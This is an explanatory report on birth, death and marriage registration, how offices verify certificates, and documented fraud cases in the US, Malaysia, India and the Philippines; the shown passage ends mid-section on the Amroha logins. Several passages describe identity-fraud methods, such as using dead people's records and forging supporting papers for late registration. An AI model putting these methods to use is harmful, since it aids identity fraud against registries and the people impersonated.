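# AI-Generated Documents and the Integrity of Birth, Death and Marriage Registration

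## How a birth, death or marriage becomes an official record

Civil registration is the continuous, compulsory official recording of births, deaths, marriages and other events such as divorces and adoptions. In each district, an official authorised by law, called a civil registrar, records what happened, when, where and to whom. The state treats that record as legal proof. Governments use these records to calculate birth and death rates. People use them to prove their age or parentage, a marriage or a relative's death, usually by showing a certificate, which is a certified copy or extract of the record.

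Birth certificates attract forgers because other offices accept them as grounds for issuing a passport, a national ID number or a benefit. A birth certificate is often the first identity document a person owns, and specialists in document fraud call it a breeder document because it can be used to obtain others. Generative AI matters here because registrars and passport clerks rely heavily on documents. A registrar may act on a hospital letter or an old school record, and a passport clerk on a certificate. An AI-made document (one that a generative model or AI agent has wholly generated, or whose text or images it has altered) could stand in for any of these. The damage it could do depends on what each office does with the document.

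The United Nations sets out the international model for registration in two publications. *Principles and Recommendations for a Vital Statistics System* (2014) is the third revision of a text first published in 1953, and the *Handbook on Civil Registration and Vital Statistics Systems* (2021) is more practical. Countries depart from the model in many ways, but the steps are similar enough to illustrate with one birth.

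### From the birth to the register

Suppose a girl is born in a district hospital. Staff fill in a birth notification form with details from the mother, and the hospital administrator certifies that the birth took place. Under the United Nations model, the hospital keeps one copy, gives another to the family and sends the original to the local registrar. The form usually includes details the registrar doesn't need, such as birth weight, because health statisticians use it too.

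This notification cannot become a legal record. UNICEF's *The Right Start in Life* (2024) describes it as having "no value other than as a control". It is useful because the registrar hears of the birth from someone other than the family. The legal step is the declaration, in which an informant, normally a parent, formally reports the birth to the registrar and supplies the facts. The registrar checks the papers for accuracy and completeness, then writes and signs the register entry. The birth is then on record, and the registrar can issue the certificate.

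There is less evidence for the record when a child is born at home. A midwife or traditional birth attendant should complete the notification, and in some countries a village chief does it. If none of them can, a parent or close relative reports the birth orally, and many countries then ask for one or more witnesses. The United Nations warns that entries for home births may be less accurate, especially where no doctor or midwife attended.

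Hospital births can also be registered late, incompletely or not at all. In Jamaica, many hospitals used to withhold birth notifications from mothers who had not paid their bills. Registrars also recorded many children without a name because the mothers never came to the office to finish the formalities. The government then posted registration officers in hospitals to complete registration at the bedside. According to the United Nations, between 2005 and 2017 the share of hospital-born children registered with a name rose from 27.8 to 98.7 per cent, and the share registered within three months rose from 90.0 to 99.7 per cent.

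The girl's certificate may then go unused for years. A school may ask for it when she enrols, and a passport office or the national ID agency may ask for it later. It can also protect her. If she is fourteen and an employer or would-be husband claims she is older, the certificate is evidence of her real age. A Tanzanian mother of seven told UNICEF that her eldest child got a certificate only because a college required one for entry.

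In a fully digital system, much of this happens without the family carrying documents. The hospital sends an electronic notification, the registrar assigns the child a personal identification number when recording the birth, and the central registry passes new records to the national identity system, daily in many countries.

### The entry and the certificate

The registry keeps the register entry, on paper or in a database, and issues a certificate that people take away. A family that loses its certificate can ask for another because the registry still has the entry. A forger who alters a certificate does not change the entry.

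The entry can also change after the certificate is issued. When a court approves an adoption, the registrar typically prepares a new birth record naming the adoptive parents, keeps the old record number and seals the original. A court may also decide paternity years after the birth. Some countries let registrars enter a newborn as "Baby Girl" and add the name later, because some communities wait days or weeks to name a child. An old certificate can therefore differ from the current entry even though nobody has done anything wrong. The United Nations asks registries to log every amendment so that a clerk can trace a record back to its original form.

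A certificate may be a full copy of the entry or a shorter abstract, which a clerk may write out by hand if the original is an old paper record. The United Nations recommends printing certificates on paper with features that are hard to reproduce, such as watermarks, holograms and intaglio printing, which leaves raised ink. These features help to show that a registry issued the certificate, but not that the entry it was copied from is true. That depends on the evidence the registrar accepted.

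### What changes for a death or a marriage

Registering a death follows the same steps but requires one more document, the medical certificate of cause of death. The attending doctor lists in order the conditions that led to the death, from the underlying cause to the immediate one. A relative separately supplies the personal facts, and somebody has to match the two sets of papers, which can be difficult when a patient from a village dies in a city hospital. For a violent or unnatural death, a coroner or other investigating authority certifies the cause, sometimes long afterwards. In the meantime, the registrar should enter the death with the cause marked as pending.

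In many rural areas no doctor sees the body. Health workers may then carry out a verbal autopsy, a structured interview with the family about the dead person's symptoms. The method gives reasonable estimates of causes of death for a population, but it is too uncertain for individuals, and the United Nations says a cause found this way should never go into a legal document.

Families have reason to register a death because they need the certificate to settle an estate or claim a pension. Some countries also forbid burial or cremation without a permit from the registrar. This rule works where cemeteries are fenced and staffed, but elsewhere people bury their dead without official papers, and the registry may have no record of the death. The dead person's birth entry then still looks like that of a living adult, which makes identity fraud easier. Under the United Nations model, the registry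 should retire a person's identification number at death, but it can do so only if someone reports the death.

Marriage differs from birth and death because it is itself a legal act, and nobody can examine it afterwards as a doctor examines a body. The bride and groom are the informants. The officiant may be a religious leader, a justice of the peace, a court clerk or a community leader, and either the officiant or the couple must inform the registry. Many countries also require witnesses to sign, and England and Wales require two. The proof of a marriage is therefore the word of people who took part in it. Because customs vary widely, the United Nations offers no standard procedure and asks only that countries register every marriage according to their own law.

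### Registries that run on paper

In a mostly paper system, the girl's entry is a few lines of handwriting in a bound book. The local office keeps a photocopy, a carbon copy or the book itself, and sends the original form to the national or provincial registry, which reviews, indexes and stores it. Anyone who wants a certificate thirty years later has to know which office holds the entry and roughly when the registrar made it, so that a clerk can look for the page.

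Many countries keep some records on paper and others in a database. They may have microfilmed or scanned some of the old volumes, while new births are entered in a computer in the towns and in a book in the countryside. The United Nations describes such hybrids as common during the change to digital records. A scan is only a picture of a page, so a registry can't search its scanned archive until someone types in the names and dates.

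The lack of links between offices causes more trouble than the handwriting. Without a shared database, a passport clerk in the capital cannot look up the entry behind a certificate from a distant district. The clerk must either write to the district and wait or judge the certificate by its appearance. It is also hard to notice when the same child has an entry in two districts. The United Nations wants every record to carry a unique number so that computers can find duplicates, but notes that this is harder in countries where each province runs registration under its own law.

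Keeping records only in local books also harms honest people. A family that has fled a war may be unable to return to the only office that holds its records, or the fighting may have destroyed those records. A nationwide database would let the family obtain its certificates anywhere in the country.

### How many people have no entry

UNICEF estimates that 77 per cent of the world's children under five have had their births registered and about 150 million have not. Another 55 million are registered, according to their families, but have no certificate, so more than 200 million young children lack one. These world totals come from UNICEF's 2024 report. The agency posted new country data in *Birth registration data* on 1 June 2026.

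| Region | Under-fives on a birth register (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Northern America and Europe | 100 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 95 |
| East and South-East Asia | 94 |
| North Africa and West Asia | 86 |
| Central and South Asia | 78 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 51 |
| Oceania, without Australia and New Zealand | 26 |

Birth registration rates vary widely within regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 88 per cent of children under five are registered in the south and 41 per cent in the east. In Côte d'Ivoire, 96 per cent of under-fives were registered by 2021, but only about half had a certificate. Worldwide, children in the poorest fifth of households are a quarter less likely to be registered than those in the richest fifth. Even where registration is free, families may have to travel for a day to register a birth.

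The numbers are less reliable than they look. In most low- and middle-income countries they come from household surveys, and UNICEF cautions that parents may mistake reporting a birth to a church or village chief for registering it, or a vaccination card for a birth certificate. Some of the 55 million children without a certificate may therefore have no entry in the register either. Surveys and registries also measure different things. According to the statistics site Our World in Data, a registry typically reports the share of all births it recorded, often within a set time, whereas a survey gives the share of children under five who were registered by the date of the interview.

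Worldwide, only 71 per cent of infants under one are registered, compared with 77 per cent of children under five. The gap suggests that many families register a child after its first birthday, often when a clinic or school asks for papers.

The share of adults with a birth record reflects how complete registration was when they were born. India registered 56 per cent of births in 2000 and 88.8 per cent in 2014, according to the United Nations. People born in 2000 are now about 26, an age at which many need a passport or a job. India registered a smaller share of deaths than births in 2014, at 74.3 per cent. Across Asia and the Pacific, about 3.7 million deaths a year go unregistered, the United Nations regional commission ESCAP reported in *CRVS Insight* (2026).

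### Why registries accept late claims

Registries allow late registration, sometimes decades after the event, based on supporting papers and witnesses, because refusing it would leave these people without legal proof of their birth for life. The United Nations calls a registration "late" if it is made after the deadline but within a grace period, usually one year, and "delayed" if it is made after that, but "late registration" is commonly used for both. Governments in Asia and the Pacific have adopted targets for registering people throughout their lives as well as at birth, according to the United Nations' *Progress Made on Civil Registration and Vital Statistics* (2025).

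The longer a birth goes unregistered, the more evidence a registrar needs. Within the first year, the ordinary record completed by the birth attendant and the registrar is generally enough. After that, the registrar may ask for affidavits from people who were present, a medical record from the pregnancy, or a rent or tax bill that shows where the family lived. For a 45-year-old, the United Nations expects a judicial procedure and suggests school, baptismal, voting or hospital records as proof. It advises registries to require at least as much evidence as the strictest outside agency would, list the documents on the entry and vouch for their authenticity, so that the applicant has to prove the birth only once.

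Under that advice, much depends on a single decision. If the registrar accepts a forged school record, every later office will receive a genuine certificate and have little reason to ask how the entry was made. The United Nations therefore treats lax requirements as a risk to the whole system. UNICEF, concerned about people who remain unregistered, urges governments to simplify the same procedure, and cites Burundi, which for a time dropped the fee and the need for a provincial official's authorisation. Both positions have merit. Strict rules stop some false claims, but they require old papers, and people whose births went unrecorded often have few.

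### Three ways a false identity gets through

Fraud can enter at the certificate, at the register or at the moment when someone presents the paper.

A counterfeit certificate either has no matching entry in the register or differs from its entry. The forger may have printed the whole certificate or changed one date on a real one. The registry has made no mistake, and a clerk who can check the certificate against the register will normally find the discrepancy.

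A false entry in the register records something untrue. The United Nations gives the example of "simulated births", in which a couple avoid the adoption process by registering another woman's baby as their own. The registrar, whose role is administrative, may not notice. Certificates issued from such an entry are genuine, so checking them against the register won't reveal the falsehood.

In impostor use, the register entry and the certificate are both genuine and accurate, but the person presenting the certificate is not the person it describes. Birth certificates are vulnerable to this because a newborn's record contains almost no information about what the adult will look like.

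| | Register entry | Certificate | Person presenting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfeit certificate | Missing or different | Forged or altered | Anyone |
| False entry | Untrue | Genuine, with untrue contents | Usually the person it names |
| Impostor use | True | Genuine, with true contents | Someone else |

Forgery can play a part in all three. A man who forges a school record to obtain a late birth registration ends up with a false entry in the register. Examining his birth certificate will not expose him, because the certificate is real. The registry could have stopped him when he presented the school record.

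## How offices check the certificates they are shown

A passport clerk who receives a birth certificate needs to know whether a registry issued it, whether its contents are true and whether it describes the applicant. The clerk can inspect the paper, compare it with the applicant's other documents, ask the issuing registry to confirm it (a source check) or question the applicant. A certificate can pass several of these checks and still be part of a fraud.

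| Check | What the office needs | Time | Counterfeit certificate | False entry | Impostor use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting paper, seal and signature | A genuine specimen from the same registry and period | Minutes | Catches crude work | Misses it | Misses it |
| Comparing documents | Other papers that state the same facts | Minutes to hours | Catches it if another paper disagrees | Sometimes catches it | Sometimes catches it |
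| Source check | Details precise enough to find the entry, and a registry that replies | Seconds online, days to months by letter | Catches nearly all | Misses it | Misses it, unless the registry has recorded the owner's death |
| Interview | The applicant or a witness, and facts the officer has confirmed elsewhere | Minutes to hours | Sometimes catches it | Sometimes catches it | Has the best chance of catching it |

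### Inspecting paper, seals and signatures

Inspecting a certificate is quick, but it works only if the clerk knows what a genuine certificate from the issuing office looked like in the year of issue. In the United States, where states, counties and towns all issue certificates, few clerks could know this. The evidence comes from several inquiries by the internal auditor of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

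*Birth Certificate Fraud* (1988), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports on visits to eleven states and New York City, where inspectors held more than 200 discussions with registrars, fraud investigators and counter staff. The inspectors chose many places with big cities, ports or borders because they expected the most fraud there. For a later report of the same title (2000), inspectors from the same office surveyed the 57 main registries of the states and territories by post, received 53 replies, and interviewed officials in five states and New York City. Neither study tested clerks with known forgeries, so the findings are counts of offices and forms, plus what officials believed about fraud.

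In 1988 nearly 7,000 local offices issued certificates, each with its own seal and signature. The inspectors estimated that offices in the places they had studied used about one and a half varieties of certificate each. Applying that ratio nationwide gave at least 10,000 varieties, not counting older forms that people still had. In 2000 the inspectors counted 6,422 issuing offices, and a federal forensic laboratory estimated that more than 14,000 valid versions existed. Different people made the two estimates using different methods, so the higher figure is not evidence of a rise.

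This variety has several ordinary causes. Registrars told the inspectors that they changed paper or format every eight to ten years. Signatures changed whenever a county elected a new clerk, and some states switched paper supplier every year because the law required them to buy from the lowest bidder. Birth certificates also never expire, so even if every registry adopted a single design tomorrow, clerks would go on receiving the old ones for a lifetime.

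Many certificates had few features worth inspecting, so a missing watermark was little reason to reject one. Half of the twelve state-level offices visited for the 1988 study did not use security paper. One registrar put the extra cost of banknote-type paper at 13 cents or more a copy. By 2000 every state registry used some kind of security paper, but 27 of the 51 main registries that issued certified photocopies of birth records used watermarks, and 9 used ultraviolet ink. One local office printed its certificates on plain white bond paper.

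The clerks had little time or training. In 1988 they handled between 30 and 350 birth certificates a week. At the top of that range, a clerk working forty hours on nothing else would have had less than seven minutes for each one. As many as 40 per cent came from other states. Staff noticed two or three suspicious certificates a month and rejected few of those, and one supervisor admitted that they "wouldn't know a counterfeit" on sight. The Social Security Administration, which issues the number that Americans need for work and benefits, did not credit its staff for detecting forgeries when it assessed their performance. In 2000 welfare and food-stamp offices told the inspectors that they detected virtually no birth certificate fraud.

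Agencies that did look for forgeries concentrated on erasures, smudges, correction fluid, misspellings and crooked margins. An AI-made document may have none of these. Software can search for subtler traces, but it also makes errors. An office that accepts photocopies or scans also loses most of the evidence that inspection could reveal. In a case from the 1988 study, a Social Security employee invented 25 beneficiaries over ten years by whiting out the name on a photocopied certificate, typing in a new one and photocopying the result. She received about $360,000 before anyone found out.

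Inspecting a certificate cannot reveal that a genuine one is in the wrong hands, and in 2000 this was the kind of fraud investigators mostly found. Passport staff said that 85 per cent of the birth certificate fraud they encountered involved impostors with genuine certificates. Staff at the El Paso Intelligence Center, a federal clearing house for reports of smuggling and document fraud, put the figure at 90 per cent of the false claims they saw. Both figures are officials' estimates of the fraud they caught. They exclude false entries and skilled counterfeits that went unnoticed, so the true mix could be quite different.

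Impostors could easily get other people's birth certificates. In 2000, 14 states had some offices where practically anyone could look up birth records or buy a copy of another person's certificate. Of the 52 main registries that served customers in person, 30 asked for identification, as did 11 of the 53 that took postal requests. California law forbade staff to ask for it. Since 2003, California has reserved full certified copies for the person named, close relatives and a few others, and has marked the copies it sells to everyone else as invalid for proving identity.

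### Comparing the applicant's documents

A clerk can check the certificate for conflicts with a school record, a parent's certificate, an old passport or a hospital letter. This takes minutes if the papers are already in the file, and longer if the applicant has to fetch them. A forger who changes a date of birth on one document has to change it on every other document that repeats it, and may not know which ones the office will see. A record made before the fraud may also contradict a false entry, which a clerk could not detect by examining the certificate alone.

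The papers have to be independent, however. A driver's licence issued on the basis of a birth certificate will match it even if the certificate is false. One man in the 1988 study obtained death certificates for two people born within a couple of years of him, used the details to get their birth certificates, and took those to the driver's licence office for identity cards. He then had the two matching documents that the Social Security Administration required for a new number. The HHS Office of Inspector General pointed out in 2000 that someone can also use identity papers obtained with a false birth certificate to buy a genuine one.

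Honest applicants' documents often conflict with each other, for instance after an adoption or a late naming, and a clerk who treats every mismatch as fraud will turn these applicants away. A mismatch is a reason to ask the registry or the applicant for an explanation.

### Asking the registry

In a source check, the office sends the certificate's details to the registry, which answers whether it holds a matching entry. The forger's skill no longer matters, because the clerk relies on a record the forger has not altered. Of the four checks, this is by far the strongest against counterfeits, but for a long time it was slow.

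Immigration officers told the inspectors in 2000 that they had detained people with suspect certificates and could not get a quick answer from the registry. Passport staff could send only a limited number of queries to a Social Security office in Baltimore, so they had to choose which doubtful applications to pursue. Some offices already had a better arrangement. In 1983 California agreed to lend the San Francisco passport office copies of its birth and death records, and in 1985 staff there caught at least eight applications that used dead people's birth certificates.

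That result was possible only because the office also held death records. A registry that has not linked a death to the birth entry will confirm the dead person's birth certificate, and an impostor can use it. In the 2000 survey, 30 registrars said they usually notified other states of a death one to three months afterwards, and four said it took a year or more. Most states lacked the staff to match every death to a birth record, and many began with infants or with people under 45. Six did not mark "deceased" on certified copies of dead people's birth certificates.

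The largest change since then is Electronic Verification of Vital Events (EVVE), a network run by NAPHSIS, the registrars' national association. An authorised agency enters the details on a certificate, and the network checks them against the state's database. The agency learns within seconds whether they match, and can also learn that the person has died. The REAL ID Act of 2005 gave states a reason to use such a service by requiring them to verify an applicant's documents with the issuing agency before granting a driving licence that federal agencies will accept. The federal rule of 2008 directs states towards EVVE for birth certificates where the records are available. Clerks using EVVE no longer need to recognise thousands of formats, but the result still depends on how completely and accurately the state has entered its records.

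A source check cannot expose a false entry, but an office can also ask what evidence the registrar accepted. But in 2000, 47 states accepted affidavits of personal knowledge as proof for a late registration, and 14 issued the resulting certificates without a summary of the evidence. An agency in another state could not tell from such a certificate that an entry made decades after the birth was based on a relative's word.

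### Questioning the applicant

Of the four checks, only the interview directly concerns the person at the counter. It works if the officer asks something the real owner would know and an impostor would not, and has the right answer from another source, but both conditions are hard to meet.

In 1988 the inspectors examined 21 application forms that registries used for certificate requests. Of the items on nearly all the forms, only the mother's maiden name was hard for an outsider to know, and an outsider could find it on a death certificate. Fewer than half of the forms included harder questions, such as the parents' places of birth or the mother's address at the time. State offices received most requests by post or telephone, usually without any form.

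One impostor in the study failed an identity check by chance. A young cemetery caretaker bought the birth certificate of a baby who had died many years earlier and tried to open a bank account with it. The bank teller was the baby's mother. Officers normally have no such independent knowledge of the person a certificate describes.

Witnesses can help when there are few documents. One city on the Mexican border required a police officer to visit soon after every midwife delivery to verify that the birth had taken place in the United States. Decades after a birth, the witness is usually a relative, who may be honestly mistaken or may want the application to succeed. Applicants know about their births only from what others told them, so an uncertain answer about a grandparent's village is poor evidence of fraud. Applicants may also answer fluently only because they have read the file.

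### Why safer passports put pressure on the application

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for passports, has based its advice on these weaknesses. It argues that because passports have become much harder to forge, criminals have turned to applying for genuine ones with false supporting evidence. If they succeed, the passport will pass every test at the border because the document itself is genuine.

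The argument is plausible but hard to measure, because a successful false application leaves little trace. Officials HHS inspectors interviewed in 2000 described a similar shift towards the documents used to obtain other identity papers. They said the birth certificate became the "path of least resistance" as agencies improved Social Security cards, driving licences and immigration papers. Passport staff added that an impostor was almost impossible to detect once he or she held a genuine passport.

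ICAO's guidance on evidence of identity, which it published as a guide for passport authorities in 2018, sets out three things for an office to establish:

- The claimed identity exists, and its owner is still alive.
- The applicant is the person to whom it belongs, and nobody else is claiming it.
- The applicant uses that identity in daily life.

A birth certificate can support only part of the first point. The office needs birth and death records for the rest, and an interview, a photograph or biometrics for the second. For the third, it can check what officials call a social footprint, the school, tax, health or bank records that a person builds up over years. A counterfeiter can produce one certificate in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to place twenty years of consistent entries in several organisations' databases. This check is also hard to pass for someone who has never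 had a bank account or a formal job, and the guidance leaves each country to decide which records its people can reasonably be expected to have.

### Seven grandparents and a football team

A dispute over footballers' nationality shows how the four checks apply to one set of certificates. FIFA, football's world governing body, lets a player with a newly acquired nationality represent that country only if he, a parent or a grandparent was born there, or he has lived there long enough. Between March and June 2025 the Football Association of Malaysia (FAM) asked FIFA to confirm that seven foreign-born players qualified through a grandparent. For each player it submitted his new Malaysian passport and a grandparent's birth certificate giving a birthplace in what is now Malaysia.

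FIFA confirmed all seven players by 9 June, some of them on the day it received the enquiry. On 10 June they played in a 4–0 win over Vietnam, and two of them scored. FIFA received a complaint on 11 June. The complainant was suspicious because the players had only recently arrived in Malaysia and had become citizens very quickly. FIFA's staff then obtained the grandparents' records from the families' countries of origin. FIFA (2025) gives the results in its appeal decision of 3 November.

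| Player | Grandparent's birthplace on the submitted certificate | Birthplace in the original record | Date of the registry's copy (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gabriel Felipe Arrocha | Malacca | Santa Cruz de la Palma, Spain | 20 June |
| Facundo Garcés | George Town, Penang | Villa María Selva, Argentina | 13 June |
| Rodrigo Holgado | George Town, Penang | Caseros, Argentina | 16 July |
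| Imanol Machuca | George Town, Penang | Roldán, Argentina | 13 June |
| João Vítor Brandão Figueiredo | Johor | Abre Campo, Brazil | 12 June |
| Jon Irazábal | Kuching, Sarawak | Guernica, Spain | 17 June |
| Héctor Hevel | Malacca | The Hague, Netherlands | 25 August |

The first copy came a day after the complaint and the last about eleven weeks after it. FIFA's disciplinary judges stressed that staff had obtained the originals without hindrance. The German broadcaster DW reported that the judges took this to show a "lack of proper diligence" at FAM. FIFA could also have written to the registries before it cleared the players, but it argued that its clearance letters depended on the documents being truthful.

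Once the committee had the originals, it found that almost everything except the birthplace matched in the certificates it compared line by line. The Garcés certificate was in Spanish but gave the birthplace in English. The Machuca certificate gave it in faulty Spanish and without capitals, as "federacion do malaya", although the rest of the document used capitals correctly. A competent AI tool would have avoided these errors. The committee also noted that several of the forgeries lacked the QR code or verification code found on the registry's copies. But the genuine older certificates that Garcés and Holgado had sent to their intermediaries lacked it too, so a clerk who relied on the code would also have rejected those.

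Comparing documents could have raised suspicion in June. FAM's file on Garcés included his father's 1961 birth certificate, which described the grandfather as Argentine. This was a reason to ask where the grandfather was born, though it did not prove his birthplace, since a man born in George Town could have become an Argentine citizen. The certificate for Arrocha's grandmother gave her birthplace as Malacca but her parents' home as a street in Santa Cruz de la Palma.

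At the hearing on 30 October, six of the seven players said that their grandparents came from Malaysia, and Garcés said he did not know. Arrocha first said that his grandmother was born in Spain, then corrected himself. Six players had filed messages in which they sent their agents or friends certificates with no Malaysian birthplace, but they said they had never read the certificates. The committee called this wilful blindness. It based its finding about the birthplaces on registry records and a written acknowledgement from FAM's general secretary, rather than on the players' memories. The general secretary had acknowledged that staff altered the contents of certificates they received from the agents. FAM described these changes as administrative adjustments made without the players' knowledge.

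FAM also produced birth certificates for the grandparents from Malaysia's National Registration Department, and argued that FIFA should respect the acts of a sovereign state. A source check with the department might well have confirmed them. But its director general had stated that officials could not find the original handwritten birth records and had issued "an official copy" based on other evidence. Most fields on the certificates were blank. The certificate for a birth registered in 1956 named the informant as "Gabriel Palmero", a name also used for Arrocha, who was born in 2002. The committee gave these certificates almost no weight and preferred the foreign records, which had verifiable codes and consistent details. It did not challenge the players' Malaysian passports, since a government may grant citizenship to people who do not meet FIFA's rules.

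The committee upheld FAM's fine of 350,000 Swiss francs, along with a fine of 2,000 francs and a twelve-month ban for each player. In a separate ruling on 12 December, FIFA (2025) recorded three friendly matches in which some of the players had appeared as 3–0 defeats and fined FAM another 10,000 francs. FAM appealed the forgery case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which confirmed FAM's fine and the players' twelve-month bans on 5 March 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia loses appeal against FIFA in case of fake documents* (2026).

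## How false birth certificates are made and false births registered

In the Malaysian football case, somebody altered genuine certificates. In India in 2026, forgers sold complete certificates for a small fee through websites, shops and messaging apps, and customers did not need a genuine one to start from. Other fraudsters got false births into the register itself through late registrations, stolen passwords or officials who cooperated.

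Nearly all the evidence comes from news outlets quoting police and municipal officials, often within days of an arrest. Officials can reliably say whether their own register contains an entry, but their accounts of who was behind a fraud and how far it spread were early theories that no court had tested when the reports appeared.

### A website in Bhopal

In September 2026, officials at the municipal corporation that registers births and deaths in Bhopal, India, described a website that sold fake copies of its certificates for 20 rupees, well under one US dollar, according to Free Press Journal's *Fake Birth, Death Certificates For Just ₹20, Suspected Network Surfaces In Bhopal* (2026). Customers paid online and received a certificate in the municipal format without submitting any supporting papers. Officials who compared the site with the Indian government's own portal thought that professionals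 had built it.

The copies also carried a replica of the registrar's digital signature. On a genuine certificate, this is a code that the issuer computes with a secret key, and the forgers presumably copied only its appearance. Bhopal's registrar said that staff often receive certificates that look genuine but turn out to be fake when scanned through the official portal.

Two requests to the registry exposed the trade. Police in the Govindpura area, investigating passport fraud, asked the corporation to verify birth certificates that applicants had submitted. A few days later an insurance company asked about the death certificate of a 20-year-old woman. Officials found that it was also fake and came from the software they suspected in the passport cases. They said they were detecting at least two false certificates a week on average. Sales must have been much higher, since two certificates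 a week at 20 rupees each would bring in only 40 rupees.

The passport investigation shows how long a counterfeit can go undetected when nobody checks it with the registry. Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Municipal Corporation Finds No Records Of 5 Birth Certificates* (2026) reported that 40 people went through passport verification between 2023 and 2025 using the address of one Buddhist monastery. In January 2024, police recommended cancelling the passports of four applicants whose documents did not establish that they were Indian citizens. But they did not open their first criminal case until September 2026, within a day of the corporation's reply that it had no record of five other applicants' birth certificates.

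Gathering the files was slow. Police obtained records of 26 applications from the passport office in Bhopal and asked the office in Guwahati, in India's north-east, for information on 13 more. They could not trace the last application because they had the wrong number for it. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's biometric national ID number, refused to disclose the applicants' earlier addresses, citing privacy rules.

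Ten days after the criminal case, Free Press Journal reported that a state police task force had linked 39 passports to a monastery in the same neighbourhood and 30 to an address in the town of Dabra. The birth certificates used to obtain them were missing from the municipal records. The two reports disagree about the years, and the 39 passports may come from the 26 and 13 applications that police had already located. Either way, the passport offices issued real passports based on certificates that one query to the corporation would have exposed.

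### Shops, a hospital and a messaging app

Forged papers cost far more in Mumbai, where police arrested four men in August 2026. Pudhari (2026), a Marathi newspaper, reported that the group charged 2,000 to 2,500 rupees and worked inside a centre that handled Aadhaar cards.

Police made the discovery without any registry's involvement, after an inspector received a tip about forged Aadhaar and tax cards. They sent a decoy customer to a shop in the suburb of Dahisar. According to Kuchik in *Mumbai*, people there directed the decoy to a second business in Kandivali, where police say they found a forged birth certificate being prepared. Police raided that business and another nearby, seizing items including computers, scanners, fingerprint readers, a webcam, a machine for updating Aadhaar cards, forged birth and school-leaving certificates, and fake stamps of school principals.

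The school papers matter as much as the birth certificates because a school record is one of the supporting papers that the United Nations suggests for a late registration. A shop with a principal's stamp could make a school record for a customer to use in applying for a false registration. Police have not said that any customer did this.

The Mumbai shops charged at least a hundred times as much as the Bhopal website for a certificate that would fail the same register check. The reports do not explain the difference in price, but customers may have been paying for help from a person or for a bundle of matching papers, or they may not have known the website existed.

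Some people don't know that the certificate they hold is counterfeit. Kharade (2026), in *Mumbai Crime*, reported the complaint of a man whose son was born in a Mumbai hospital on 24 October 2022. He says he paid a doctor 1,700 rupees for the birth certificate papers and two days later received a certificate bearing the names of the state government and the municipality. He discovered the problem when he went to a municipal office to have his own name corrected. When he confronted the doctor in November 2023, the doctor allegedly gave him a second fake certificate. Police registered the case in August 2026.

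The child was real and was born where his father said. By his own account, the father had paid for what he thought was the ordinary service. If his name had been spelt correctly, the family might have kept using the certificate until a school or passport office questioned it, and a clerk would then have had reason to suspect the parents.

A third kind of business sells birth certificates over Telegram, a messaging app. Hyderabad police announced the arrest of three such sellers on 11 November 2026, according to Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu news outlet. The men could produce a certificate from any Indian state in minutes. Officers acting on a tip seized a computer and 70 finished certificates and identified one of the men as the organiser, but did not say what the certificates cost. Telegram sellers can have customers anywhere in the country, so offering every state's format made sense. It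 also made inspection harder, because a clerk in Hyderabad may know what a local certificate looks like but has probably seen few from Assam. The Pioneer's *2 booked for running inter-State racket involving fake Government ID documents* (2026) reported that Delhi police had found a comparable website in July while monitoring social media.

Queries and raids uncover different parts of the trade. The Bhopal passports and the Mumbai father's certificate came to light because somebody presented a document to the registry, so those counterfeits had already been in use, in some cases for years. Officers seized stock and equipment in the Mumbai shops and in Hyderabad, but the seventy certificates found in Hyderabad don't show how many the men had already sold.

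### Late registration in Sta. Cruz

Checking these counterfeits against the register would have exposed all of them, but the same check would confirm a certificate issued from a false entry. The largest group of false entries with a published count of certificates and charges against officials comes from Sta. Cruz, a municipality in Davao del Sur in the southern Philippines.

The route ran through late registration. An adult whose birth nobody recorded applies to the civil registry of the place where the birth occurred. Gulf News' *Fake Filipinos* lists the papers that the applicant may have to produce:

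- a sworn statement explaining the late registration, by the applicant or, for a minor, by a parent or guardian
- a certificate from the doctor or midwife, or a sworn statement by someone who was present at the birth
- a baptismal certificate and early school records, if they exist
- a voter's card or other government ID, for adults
- a certificate of residence from the barangay, the smallest unit of local government

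The local registry reviews the papers and may verify them. If it accepts them, it makes the entry, and the Philippine Statistics Authority then issues the birth certificate. The Authority issued the Sta. Cruz certificates this way, so an inspector examining one under ultraviolet light would find nothing wrong, although newspapers call them "fake" or "forged".

In July 2024 the Philippine Bureau of Immigration was investigating 200 birth certificates from Sta. Cruz. In March 2025 the National Bureau of Investigation put the number at at least 1,576, all made through late registration in 2018, 2019 and 2021. It also reported charges against four local registry employees accused of issuing false certificates to Chinese nationals, according to the Manila Bulletin editorial *Go deeper into investigation of fraudulent birth certificates* (2025). The editorial warned that a foreigner can use such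 a certificate to get a Philippine passport, a business or even public office. Lawmakers who called the scheme treason believed that a wider network supported it, but the editorial gave no evidence of one.

The lesson of the case depends on whether the charges against registry staff are true. If the NBI is right, the employees knew that the applicants were not Filipinos, and the sworn statements and baptismal certificates were needed only to complete the file. Better forgery detection would then have achieved nothing, and supervision of the office, or a second reviewer outside it, would have mattered more. If a court finds instead that the applicants tricked the staff, the quality of the supporting papers becomes the main issue. The counts are the same either way, so they cannot show which account is true.

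The number rose almost eightfold in eight months because investigators found more entries, not because of new fraud. All 1,576 entries were at least two years old when the immigration bureau announced its inquiry.

The bureau also asked the statistics authority for information on every Filipino who had obtained a certificate through late registration, to see which of them had received or used a passport. This broader method can reveal false entries that queries about single certificates would miss. It also puts many people under suspicion because their parents never registered them, and most of them presumably have nothing to hide.

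### Stolen logins in Amroha

In Amroha district in Uttar Pradesh, India, fraudsters seem to have gained access to the birth register without persuading or bribing anyone. Each of the district's 576 village councils has an account on the government's birth registration system, which the council's secretary uses to issue certificates. On 5 October 2026, somebody used the accounts of four councils in the Mandi Dhanaura area to issue 1,322 certificates. Over the next two days, somebody issued another 498 from the account of a fifth council, Tofapur. The Hindi daily Jagran (2026) reported these counts.

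The administration noticed nothing at the time. Jagran reported on 20 October that the Tofapur certificates were discovered on 13 October, when somebody opened the account. Officials found the much larger batch from Mandi Dhanaura only afterwards, while locking every council's account.

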